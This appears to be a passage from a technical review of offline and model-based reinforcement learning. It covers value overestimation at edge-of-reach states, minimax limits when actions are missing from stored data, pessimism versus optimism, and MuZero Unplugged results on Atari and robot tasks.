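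Hallak and colleagues model this by adding more noise to the estimated values at the ends of unfamiliar branches than to those at the ends of familiar ones. Suppose two branches each have ten endings worth 0.5, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 in the familiar branch and 0.2 in the unfamiliar one. The highest estimate averages 0.58 in the familiar branch and 0.81 in the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar branch looks better though both are worth the same. In their analysis, the gap widens with the number of actions. The effect was worst in Frostbite, which has 18 actions and where the one-step search agreed with the trained agent in only 2% of states. Once they subtracted an estimate of the gap, search improved the agent's scores, and with four steps of lookahead it more than doubled them in several games.

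Those agents had learned by acting. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related failure in agents that learn to control simulated robots from stored data. These agents start from recorded states, simulate a few steps in the learned model, and train a value network and a policy on the results, without searching a tree. Researchers keep these simulated sequences, called rollouts, short so that model errors don't build up. Most methods also penalise actions where the model seems unreliable.

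If model error were the whole difficulty, a perfect model should help. To test this, Sims and colleagues gave MOBILE, one of the strongest of these methods, the true dynamics and changed nothing else. With no model error, the penalty is zero for MOBILE and for every other method that penalises only model error, so the result applies to them all. Scores are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

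| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
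| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets and between a fifth and a third on two more. Its score hardly changed on the other two, so Sims and colleagues' phrase "completely fail" is too strong for Halfcheetah.

The cause lies in how the value network learns. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves its estimate towards

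$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

Using one estimate as the target for another like this is called bootstrapping. It works if training also corrects the estimate at $s'$. But some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, are so far from the recorded ones that a rollout can reach them only on its last step, whatever the policy does. They appear in the formula as $s'$ but never as $s$, so training uses their values without ever correcting them. The policy moves towards the ones with the highest estimated values, and their errors pass back along the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 at the edge is still 0.96 four steps earlier. Since one network estimates every value, raising the values of visited states can also raise those at the edge, which raises the next targets further.

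In the experiments with a learned model and no penalty, estimated values grew past 10 billion. Values that large would require rewards of around 100 million per step. The model predicted rewards between 2 and 5 per step, close to the true ones, so overestimated rewards can't explain the growth.

Sims and colleagues then reproduced the failure in an environment small enough to inspect. An agent moves about a plane, starting inside a square. A full run lasts 30 steps, but the agent trains on 10-step rollouts that use the exact dynamics. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. After that, the agent began heading for places it had never visited, and eventually it ignored the rewards and went to an arbitrary spot at the edge. The agent learned the task when the researchers supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, a change that affected only 0.4% of the states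 in training.

The correct values are unknown in a real problem, so RAVL tries to identify the states where its value estimates are likely to be wrong. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The estimates differ more for edge-of-reach states, so these states get lower values. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best earlier methods.

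Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because a model's uncertainty tends to be high in the same places where values go uncorrected. Their evidence is moderate. The correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among value networks ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 across datasets. They also note that the models in these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts. Where a model is badly wrong about unseen actions, both problems can occur together, and fixing the values would not supply the missing rewards.

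Longer rollouts can also help, because they give less weight to the uncorrected value at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a tradeoff in which longer rollouts accumulate less error from bootstrapping but more from the model. Ni and colleagues let each rollout continue until their models disagreed too much. On twelve robot datasets, the average score was 80.1 with the most permissive limit on disagreement, under which rollouts often ran for hundreds of steps, and 22.5 with the strictest. Their method did less well on data with narrow coverage, where it was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets.

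### Good predictions, poor plans

A model can also predict well on average and still be a poor guide to which action is better. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that plan towards a goal image by predicting internal states, without a reward predictor. It tests whether a small separate network can identify which action was taken in a real step from the model's internal states before and after that step. If the network can't, the model represents different actions in much the same way, and a planner has little basis for choosing between them.

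On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, this test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction error. Training a model to make actions easier to recover from real steps raised its success rate from 74% to 84%. Training it to make actions easier to recover from its own predicted steps raised the rate only to 78%, even though the actions became far easier to recover from those predictions. In several models trained this second way, a network that had learned to recover actions from predicted steps did badly on real ones, because the predictions encoded each action in a way that didn't match its real effect.

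On two simpler tasks both kinds of training helped about equally, so the difference between them may matter mainly when the control problem is hard. Chen and colleagues didn't vary which actions the data contained. Their test also needs recorded steps for the actions it checks, so it can't check unseen actions.

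## How much improvement can stored data guarantee?

Learning from stored data can guarantee a policy roughly as good as the best one the data cover, which is often better than the behaviour policy. It can't guarantee more than that, because if the best action is missing from the data, no algorithm is guaranteed to find it, even with unlimited data on the other actions.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

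In the three-action example, A averages 0.3, B averages 0.5 and C has no records. Suppose two worlds differ only in C's true mean, which is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The behaviour policy never takes C, so any set of 1,000 runs is equally likely in both worlds. The agent's only input is the stored data, so whatever algorithm it uses, it chooses C with the same probability $q$ in both worlds.

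If C is worth 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.4 whenever it picks something else, for an average loss of at least $0.4(1-q)$. If C is worth 0.1, the best action is B, and the agent loses 0.4 whenever it picks C, or $0.4q$ on average. The two losses add up to at least 0.4, so one of them is at least 0.2.

A million more records of A and B would determine their means almost exactly, but no number of them would change the 0.2. Trying C once would help far more. If C's reward is either 0 or 1, an agent could try it once, keep choosing it if the reward is 1, and go back to B if it is 0. That agent makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either world, for an average loss of 0.04. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds a similar pair of worlds with three states, where the data lack two actions in one of the states. In that example, a number of new trials proportional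 to $1/\epsilon$ is enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

The agent has to choose C exactly half the time to keep its largest loss to 0.2. But that is a poor way to guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy, which earns 0.32. The figures in the table hold if the recorded averages of A and B are exact and the agent chooses B whenever it doesn't choose C.

| Probability of choosing C | Earns if C is worth 0.9 | Earns if C is worth 0.1 | Largest loss against the best action | Guaranteed gain over the behaviour policy |
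|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.22 |

An agent that wants a guaranteed improvement should avoid C. If it instead wants to limit how much it might be missing, it should risk choosing C, though at $q = 0.5$ it may then do slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The data don't determine which aim is right.

The same reasoning works if C could be worth anything from 0 to 1. When the best recorded action is worth $b$, the agent minimizes its largest possible loss by choosing C with probability $1-b$, which limits the loss to $b(1-b)$. This limit is 0.25 for $b = 0.5$ but only about 0.05 for $b = 0.95$, so an unseen action matters less when the best recorded action is already close to the maximum.

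Economists have studied the same choice for governments that must adopt or reject a policy on incomplete evidence. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, in a large class of such problems, every rule with the smallest worst-case loss randomises for at least some data. It also shows that every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all possible worlds and better in some. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), randomising helps when the range that the data leave open is large compared with the noise in the data, and for C that range runs from 0 to 1.

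### The range of values that fit the data

For policies that use C only some of the time, the data determine part of the value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into the part that comes from actions inside the support and the part that comes from actions outside it. With one state, this is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{a\ \text{in support}} \pi(a)\, r(a) \;+\; \sum_{a\ \text{outside}} \pi(a)\, r(a).$$

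If a policy chooses B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, the first sum is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the second is 0.4 times an unknown number between 0 and 1. The policy's value is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7, and the data don't determine whether it beats the behaviour policy's 0.32. More records of B make the 0.3 more precise, but the range stays 0.4 wide. Such limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

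In *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014) prove a lower limit on the error of every method for estimating a policy's value. For the policy that always takes C, the worst-case mean squared error is at least 0.25. Ignoring the data and guessing 0.5 achieves this limit, because the guess is never off by more than 0.5.

Only an assumption can narrow the range. Khan and colleagues assume that the mean reward of an action changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states. If $L$ were 1 and C had averaged 0.8 in a state at distance 0.2, then C would be worth between 0.6 and 1 here, and the agent could safely prefer it to B. But the data can't confirm how fast rewards change in a region where nobody took the action, so Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for several values of $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

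Stored data can determine the difference between two policies' values without determining either value, if the unknown part is the same in both. Suppose the current policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, and a proposed policy replaces A with B. Their values are $0.18 + 0.4\,r(C)$ and $0.30 + 0.4\,r(C)$, so the proposed policy is better by exactly 0.12, whatever $r(C)$ is. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) uses this cancellation to compare policies that choose among eleven software tools, some of which never appear in the logs. In all five test runs with missing tools, the difference was identifiable for a policy that kept the current choice wherever the logs had a gap, but the sampling error was too large to certify an improvement. The unknown part cannot cancel in a comparison with the behaviour policy, which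 by definition never takes an action outside the support.

### Support divergence

The width of the range depends on how often a policy chooses unsupported actions. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call the average probability of doing so the policy's support divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a behaviour policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$D(\pi \mid \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\ \pi_0(a \mid s) = 0} \pi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

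and an analyst can estimate it from logs. "Always B" has a support divergence of 0, the policy with 40% C has 0.4, and "always C" has 1. If each run ends after one action, the range of possible values is $D$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove a theorem about a family of learning methods based on inverse propensity scoring. These methods estimate the value of a policy $\pi$ by multiplying each recorded reward by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s)$ and averaging the results. The ratio corrects for actions that the behaviour policy $\pi_0$ took more or less often than $\pi$ would. An unseen action has no recorded rewards, so it in effect counts as having a reward of zero. In the three-action example, "always C" gets an estimate of 0 and "always B" gets 0.5. If we subtract 1 from every reward, "always B" drops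 to −0.5 while "always C" stays at 0, and the method switches from B to C.

The theorem takes any set of policies that includes the behaviour policy. For some rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the method can select a policy that falls short of the best one in the set by at least

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\max_{\pi} D(\pi \mid \pi_0),$$

even with infinite data. To see why, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let every supported action pay 0 and every unsupported action pay 1. All policies then get an estimate of zero, so the method may simply keep the behaviour policy and earn nothing, while a policy with support divergence $D$ would earn $D$.

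One step of the published proof holds only if no reward is negative. When no reward is positive, the method overrates unseen actions instead of underrating them. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6, the method can miss up to 0.6 of its 0.7 loss and may then rate the two policies equally.

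The two-world argument gives a limit of the same form for every algorithm, even one that avoids these errors. Suppose every supported action is worth 0.5, and every unsupported action is worth 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. If the largest support divergence of any policy in the set is $D_{\max}$ and the agent's policy has divergence $D$, the agent loses $0.5(D_{\max} - D)$ in the first world and $0.5D$ in the second. These losses add up to $0.5\,D_{\max}$, so the larger is at least $0.25\,D_{\max}$, a quarter of the loss in the theorem.

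### When every action has some records

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a milder problem, in which the agent picks one action in a single state and every action has at least one record. They prove that for any rule there are mean rewards with which it loses, on average, at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest action. This minimum loss is on the order of 0.01 if the rarest action has 10,000 records, and of the same order as the whole range of rewards if it has only one. The formula doesn't cover an action with no records, so that case requires the two-world argument.

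They compare rules that choose the action with the highest score

$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average recorded reward and $n(a)$ the number of records. With $\alpha = 0$ the rule is greedy and goes by the averages alone. A positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, so that actions with few records get a bonus. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, which values an action by a low estimate, and lower still the fewer records it has. Perhaps surprisingly, all three rules come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case, as long as $\alpha$ isn't too large in either direction.

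They can still make quite different choices. Suppose the data held 900 records of A, ten of B and one of C, with averages of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Action | Records | Pessimistic score ($\alpha = -1$) | Greedy score | Optimistic score ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B | 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| C | 1 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The pessimistic rule picks A, the greedy rule picks B and the optimistic rule picks C. If the averages are about right, B is the best action and the greedy rule does best. If B's ten rewards were lucky and its true mean is 0.2, the pessimistic rule does best. If C's single reward was unlucky and its true mean is 0.9, the optimistic rule does best. When C has no records, its bonus or penalty becomes infinite, so the optimistic rule always picks C and the pessimistic rule never does. The greedy rule then has no average to use for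 C.

Pessimism works well if at least one good action has many records, whereas optimism needs many records of every action worse than some good one, which is a harder condition to meet. Xiao and colleagues calculate how often this difference favours pessimism when the well-recorded actions are chosen at random. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, pessimism has the smaller upper limit on loss in at least 99.6% of selections. With two actions, the guaranteed share is only half. These figures compare proven limits, not actual losses, but in simulations pessimism also performed best more often as the number of actions grew. Real behaviour policies probably favour it further, since people tend to record more of what already works.

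However, no rule is best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there is a problem where it loses many times more than another rule with good worst-case performance, and that the ratio between their losses grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

The main argument for pessimism is short enough to give in full. Suppose the true mean of each action lies within a margin $b(a)$ of its recorded average, and the agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. Then for every action $a$,

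$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

So the agent's choice is worse than any given action by at most twice that action's own margin. If B has many records, the agent does nearly as well as B or better, even if the other actions have few. This guarantee does not hold for an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction.

### How well the data cover one policy

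Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, extend this argument to problems with many states. They measure coverage by single-policy concentrability, which compares how often a policy takes each action in each state with how often that pair occurs in the data. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its (discounted) time that the policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair, and $\mu(s,a)$ the probability of that pair in the data. The concentrability $C^\pi$ is the smallest number for which

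$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

When there is only one state, a policy that always takes the same action has a concentrability of 1 divided by that action's share of the data. This is 1.1 for "always A", 10 for "always B" and infinite for "always C". The behaviour policy has a concentrability of 1.

In the one-state case, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a pessimistic rule falls short of the best action by at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $C^*$ is the concentrability of the best policy and $N$ is the number of records. When $C^*$ is 2 or more, no rule has a better worst case. $N/C^*$ is roughly the number of records of the best action, so the bound depends on how well the data cover that action, not on how well they cover the rarest one.

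This explains why Rashidinejad and colleagues can find the greedy rule much worse than pessimism, while Xiao and colleagues find the two equal in the worst case. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and has nearly all the records. Another 20 actions have one record each, and each gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of those 20 has a recorded reward of 1, in which case the greedy rule picks such an action and its reward averages 0.25. The pessimistic rule picks the best action. Under the measure Xiao and colleagues use, a problem with only one record of some action is so hard that even the greedy rule's result counts as acceptable.

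In the three-action example, the margins that Rashidinejad and colleagues use give B a low estimate of 0.345, at 95% confidence for all recorded actions together, barely above the behaviour policy's 0.32. If the averages stay the same, the low estimate rises to 0.451 with ten times as many runs and 0.485 with a hundred times as many. More runs would bring it closer to 0.5 but never above it, even if C is really worth 0.9.

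If the best action makes up more than half of the data, $C^*$ is below 2, and an even simpler rule does better. The agent copies the most common action, and its chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of records. But this works only if the agent knows that the most common action is the best one. In the three-action example, the most common action is A, and an agent that always took A would earn 0.3, which is less than the behaviour policy earns.

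The guarantees become much weaker for longer tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be as high as 100. Leaving out constants, the proven upper limit on the pessimistic method's loss falls to 1 at about ten billion records per state, times $C^*$. The corresponding lower limit falls to 1 at about a million records per state, times $C^* - 1$. These formulas are more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for deciding how much data to collect.

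### What an uncovered best policy rules out

If the best action is C, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee of coming close to the best policy no longer holds. Steier (2025) and Che (2025) conclude too much from this. Steier writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that with infinite concentrability "consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions". Che concludes in *A Tutorial* that without further interaction no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviours in the data.

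The three-action example contradicts both statements, unless "improvement" means getting close to the best policy, or "behaviours" includes every policy one could build from recorded actions. Always taking B earns 0.5, compared with the behaviour policy's 0.32, whether C is worth 0.9 or 0.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that in the one-state case their pessimistic rule competes with "any covered target policy", whether or not that policy is optimal. The stored data can't guarantee the further 0.4 that C might add.

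The best policy that the data cover can earn more than any run in the data. Suppose a task has two choices in a row, each with a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the agent faces the same second choice whatever it chose first. Half the recorded runs make the right choice first and the wrong one second, and the other half do the reverse, so every run earns 1. The data cover both right choices, and an agent that combines them earns 2.

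### Actions missing by chance

A supported action can also be missing from the data by chance. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ visits to the state is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is the 37% mentioned earlier. At the same $p$, it takes about 3,000 visits to bring the chance below 5%.

As long as the action is missing from the data, the agent is in the same position as with C. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy took C with probability 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 runs, the two worlds would still produce identical data 37% of the time, and every algorithm would lose at least 0.07 on average in one of them. After 3,000 runs, this minimum loss would drop to 0.01, but for an action outside the support it stays at 0.2.

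The chance of a gap in the data grows with the number of actions. A shop might have a million products and 1,000 recorded recommendations. The 1,000 products it recommends least often make up at most a thousandth of its recommendations, so there is at least a 37% chance that none of them appears in the data. The limit that Li, Munos and Szepesvári prove then implies that any estimator has a typical error of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the value of some policy that recommends only those products.

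Missing actions also add up over states. In 10,000 states with 1,000 visits each, an action taken with probability 0.001 would be missing from about 3,700 of them. In video games, a frame may occur only once in the data, so an agent has to generalise from one frame to another.

### When coverage is not enough

Once the agent has to generalise, good coverage may no longer be enough. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) study problems with only two actions, in which the data cover every possible policy with a concentrability of at most 16. The agent is also given two candidate value functions, and for every policy the true one is among them. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, its policy falls short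 of the best one by a fixed fraction of the highest possible value in at least one of these problems.

The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include records of it sitting on a shelf. When there are very many states, the agent rarely sees any state twice, so it can't tell which records are irrelevant, and the irrelevant ones mislead it about where its actions lead. The cube root of a million is only 100, so the result matters mostly when the number of states is enormous. This limit is also weaker than the one for unseen actions, because enough data will eventually reveal the best policy if the number of states is finite and the data cover everything, whereas the value of C can't be learned from any amount of data on A and B.

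Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data that come from real policies, as long as the records are separate steps. But Che reports a 2024 result that an agent can learn efficiently from complete runs if the data cover all policies and every value is a weighted sum of known features. The number of runs it needs still grows with the seventh power of their length.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that unseen actions can do damage even when the best policy never uses them. In their example, the data cover the best policy well, and the agent has a list of four candidate value functions that includes the true one. The list also satisfies Bellman completeness, a property many guarantees rely on, which means that applying the value-learning update to any function on the list gives a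 function that is also on the list.

The agent first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount $\Delta$. One leads to a safe final state, where the recorded action has reward 1. The other leads to a risky final state, where the recorded action has reward 0 and two unseen actions have rewards 1 and −2. An agent that knew which unseen action had reward 1 would find the two final states equally good, so the value function doesn't favor the safe one. But the agent can't know this from the data, so it needs to reach the safe state. To learn which first action leads there, it must either detect the difference $\Delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or see the same intermediate state twice, which takes about as many records as the square root of the number of states. Until then it can only guess at the first step, and it loses about 0.5 on average,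 whereas in most problems an agent that confuses two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$.

Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore divide the agent's loss into two parts: the error in estimating values, and the difficulty of choosing a policy that is safe across the remaining possibilities. The second part depends on the kind of pessimism. Suppose two possibilities remain. In the first, action $x$ earns a reward of 1 and action $y$ earns 0. In the second, $x$ earns 0.49 and $y$ earns 0.51. An agent that assumes the possibility with the lower best reward, and acts optimally under it, chooses $y$ and may fall short of the best reward by 1. An agent that compares the worst outcome of each action chooses $x$ and falls short by at most 0.02.

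## What happened when MuZero agents learned from limited data?

MuZero agents outplayed the agent that produced their data when the data included every action many times. With much less data, their results were mixed. In a game with far too many actions to record, training with tree search failed. This evidence comes mainly from four studies published between 2021 and 2023.

### Forty-six Atari games

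In 2021, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero Unplugged on stored data from 46 Atari games. The data came from an older agent, DQN, which had played 200 million frames of each game. DQN learns a value for each action and does not plan. They scored results on a scale where random play is 0% and the DQN agent is 100%.

MuZero Unplugged reached a median of 265.3%, while a network of the same design trained to imitate the recorded actions reached 54.0%. To see where the gain came from, the researchers trained the policy in three ways and let each version act with and without tree search. One way, Critic Regularized Regression (CRR), imitates only the recorded actions that look good according to a value estimate.

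| How the policy learned | Median score without search | Median score with search |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 54.0% | 169.7% |
| CRR | 155.6% | 172.5% |
| Reanalyse | 203.2% | 265.3% |

Search helped during both training and play. Even the agent that had only imitated DQN tripled its score by searching before each move. CRR's training targets are always recorded actions, whereas Reanalyse can shift probability to any action that ranks highly in its search. In these games, the predictions for unrecorded actions seem to have been accurate enough for this to help. Reanalyse has another advantage, though, because each of its targets gives a probability for every action instead of specifying only one action.

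MuZero Unplugged matched or beat DQN in 44 of 46 games. In Wizard of Wor, its margin over random play was 36 times DQN's. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the shortfall in the other two games small. That is fair for Atlantis, where the agent reached 92% of DQN's level, but not for Amidar, where it reached 62%.

### Data from a whole training run

How researchers collected these data matters a great deal for unseen actions. The datasets belong to a benchmark that Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues describe in *RL Unplugged*. The collection method comes from *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019), which trains DQN on a game and keeps everything it experiences. The data therefore come from a long series of policies, ranging from beginner to fully trained.

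DQN also makes a small share of its moves at random while it learns. If that share is 1% and the game has 18 actions, every action has a probability of at least 1 in 1,800 in every state, so all of them are in the support. Over 50 million recorded steps, the random moves alone supply about 28,000 records of each action. Most frames still have only one recorded action, but the predictor can learn about the others from similar frames.

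Many other datasets lack this variety. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) contrasts the benchmark with D4RL, where most of the data come from one or a few fixed agents. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises RL Unplugged because all its behaviour policies come from agents that learned by acting. Hospital records would not normally include treatments that doctors picked at random.

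With such data, even methods that don't plan can work without safeguards. Agarwal and colleagues trained several ordinary value-learning agents on stored data from 60 Atari games without keeping them close to the recorded actions. One of them, QR-DQN, reached a median of 118.9% and beat the fully trained DQN in 45 games. The original DQN algorithm reached only 83.4% on the same data, so good coverage alone was not enough.

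Agarwal and colleagues credit the size and diversity of the data for much of this success. They also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which standard methods failed on Atari data from a single, partly trained DQN policy. Wide action coverage is therefore a plausible reason why MuZero Unplugged needed no safeguard in Atari. But Schrittwieser and colleagues never trained it on data from a single policy, which would have been the obvious way to test this explanation.

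Recorded rewards may have helped too. The Atari agent's value targets include five recorded rewards, which limit how far its value estimates can drift from the data. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared agents trained on these targets with agents trained on the search's value estimates. The agents played 20 million frames and took 99.5% of their targets from stored games. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the median score was 126.6% with the recorded rewards and 115.3% without them.

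### One per cent of the data

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero Unplugged on small parts of the data for five games. They compared it with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. The table gives raw game scores.

| Game | DQN | CQL, 1% of data | MuZero, 1% | MuZero, 10% | MuZero, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
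| Asterix | 4,132 | 592 | 27,221 | 40,554 | 34,674 |
| Breakout | 158 | 61 | 252 | 486 | 582 |
| Pong | 18.2 | 19.3 | −16.2 | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| Q*bert | 12,275 | 14,012 | 6,953 | 16,818 | 14,943 |
| Seaquest | 3,234 | 779 | 4,964 | 8,556 | 8,412 |

Training on only 10% of the data did little harm, and in three games the agent scored higher than it did with all of it. With 1%, it still beat DQN in Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest. In Pong it played only slightly better than random play, which scores −20.3. CQL did well in exactly the two games where MuZero did badly, so neither pessimism nor planning was better in every game.

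Missing actions probably did not cause the failure in Pong. One per cent of the data is about 500,000 steps. If 1% of those steps were random moves, they would still include about 280 records of each action. The agent did have far fewer examples of each action in each kind of situation, but it also had 99% less data about everything else.

Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agents, which did about as well as DQN with 10% of the data and far worse with 1%. They dropped whole episodes at random, so the mix of policies stayed the same. In another test they kept only the first 20 million frames, recorded while DQN was still playing poorly. On most games, their agents beat the best policy that had produced those frames. Varied data from weak policies can evidently be enough to learn a better one.

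### Adding the recorded action to the search

When actions are continuous, tree search can't list them all, so MuZero draws a set of candidates from its policy and compares only those. The candidates will usually resemble the recorded actions if the agent is reanalysing its own recent play, but they may not if the data came from another agent, especially at the start of training.

The search then compares only actions for which the data contain no reward. The recorded action is not among them, so it gets no visits and the policy never learns to propose it. Schrittwieser and colleagues fixed this by adding the recorded action to the candidates at the root, with a prior of 25%. The table shows the effect on simulated robot tasks, where the best possible score is close to 1,000.

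| Task | Score with the recorded action | Score without it | Numbers in each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running as a cheetah | 799 | 101 | 6 |
| Running as a humanoid | 633 | 3 | 21 |
| Inserting a ball | 557 | 21 | 5 |
| Swimming as a fish | 585 | 80 | 5 |
| Inserting a peg | 433 | 90 | 5 |
| Standing on two legs | 760 | 736 | 6 |

Without the addition, the agent barely learned five of the six tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues compare the addition to the random noise that MuZero uses to explore, but it also guarantees that each search includes at least one action whose outcome is in the data. Their claim that the algorithm needs no special adaptation for stored data is therefore true of Atari, where the search can consider every action anyway, but hard to accept for these tasks.

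### Where MuZero's model is inaccurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how well a model predicts the results of actions its agent rarely takes, which scores alone can't show. The study trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. These agents learned by acting, so the study is only indirect evidence about learning from stored data, but it does show what a model learns from the actions its agent happened to take.

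Starting from the same state, the researchers ran each sequence of actions in the real game and in the model, and compared the total discounted rewards. They tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, then ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them.

In all three games, the error grew as a sequence became less likely. The pattern became clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents became more predictable and tried fewer alternatives. For the agents' own policies, the models' predictions were very accurate over short sequences but became worse over longer ones.

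To improve by planning, an agent needs a model that can identify a better policy before the agent has tried it. He et al. tested this by saving each agent at several points in training and using an early model to predict the rewards of the same agent's later policies. The early models made large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the comparison there covered only five steps, rather than the ten used in the other games. The errors were more pronounced over 50 steps.

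To test how these errors affected planning, He and colleagues ran tree search in the learned model with and without the policy prior. Without it, every action had the same prior probability. They also removed the value network and estimated the value at the end of each branch by playing random actions in the model.

Search without the prior worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, enough searching improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout, search with the prior never did better than the prior alone.

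This test is harsher than MuZero's normal search, because random actions soon lead to situations unlike those in training. But He and colleagues had run the same search with the true rules, so they could separate the model's errors from the weaknesses of random play. Extra simulations soon made up for the missing prior when the search used the true rules, but not when it used the learned model.

### How the policy prior restrains the search

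A policy prior is usually used for speed, since it saves the search from wasting simulations on poor moves, but He and colleagues found that it also improves accuracy. The prior learns to match the agent's behavior, and the model is most accurate for that behavior, so a search that follows the prior stays mostly where the predictions are good.

They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the simulated sequences had smaller prediction errors, and the search's visits stayed closer to the prior's probabilities. This check covered one game at one early point in training, but its results agree with the errors they measured in all three games.

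The earlier three-action example, where the predictor gave C a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.1, shows how strong the restraint can be. If A and B share the rest of the prior equally, the search would first visit C after about 70 simulations with a prior of 0.1, and after nearly 5,000 with a prior of 0.01. The search stops at 50, so in both cases it never uses C's predicted reward, and the overestimate does no harm.

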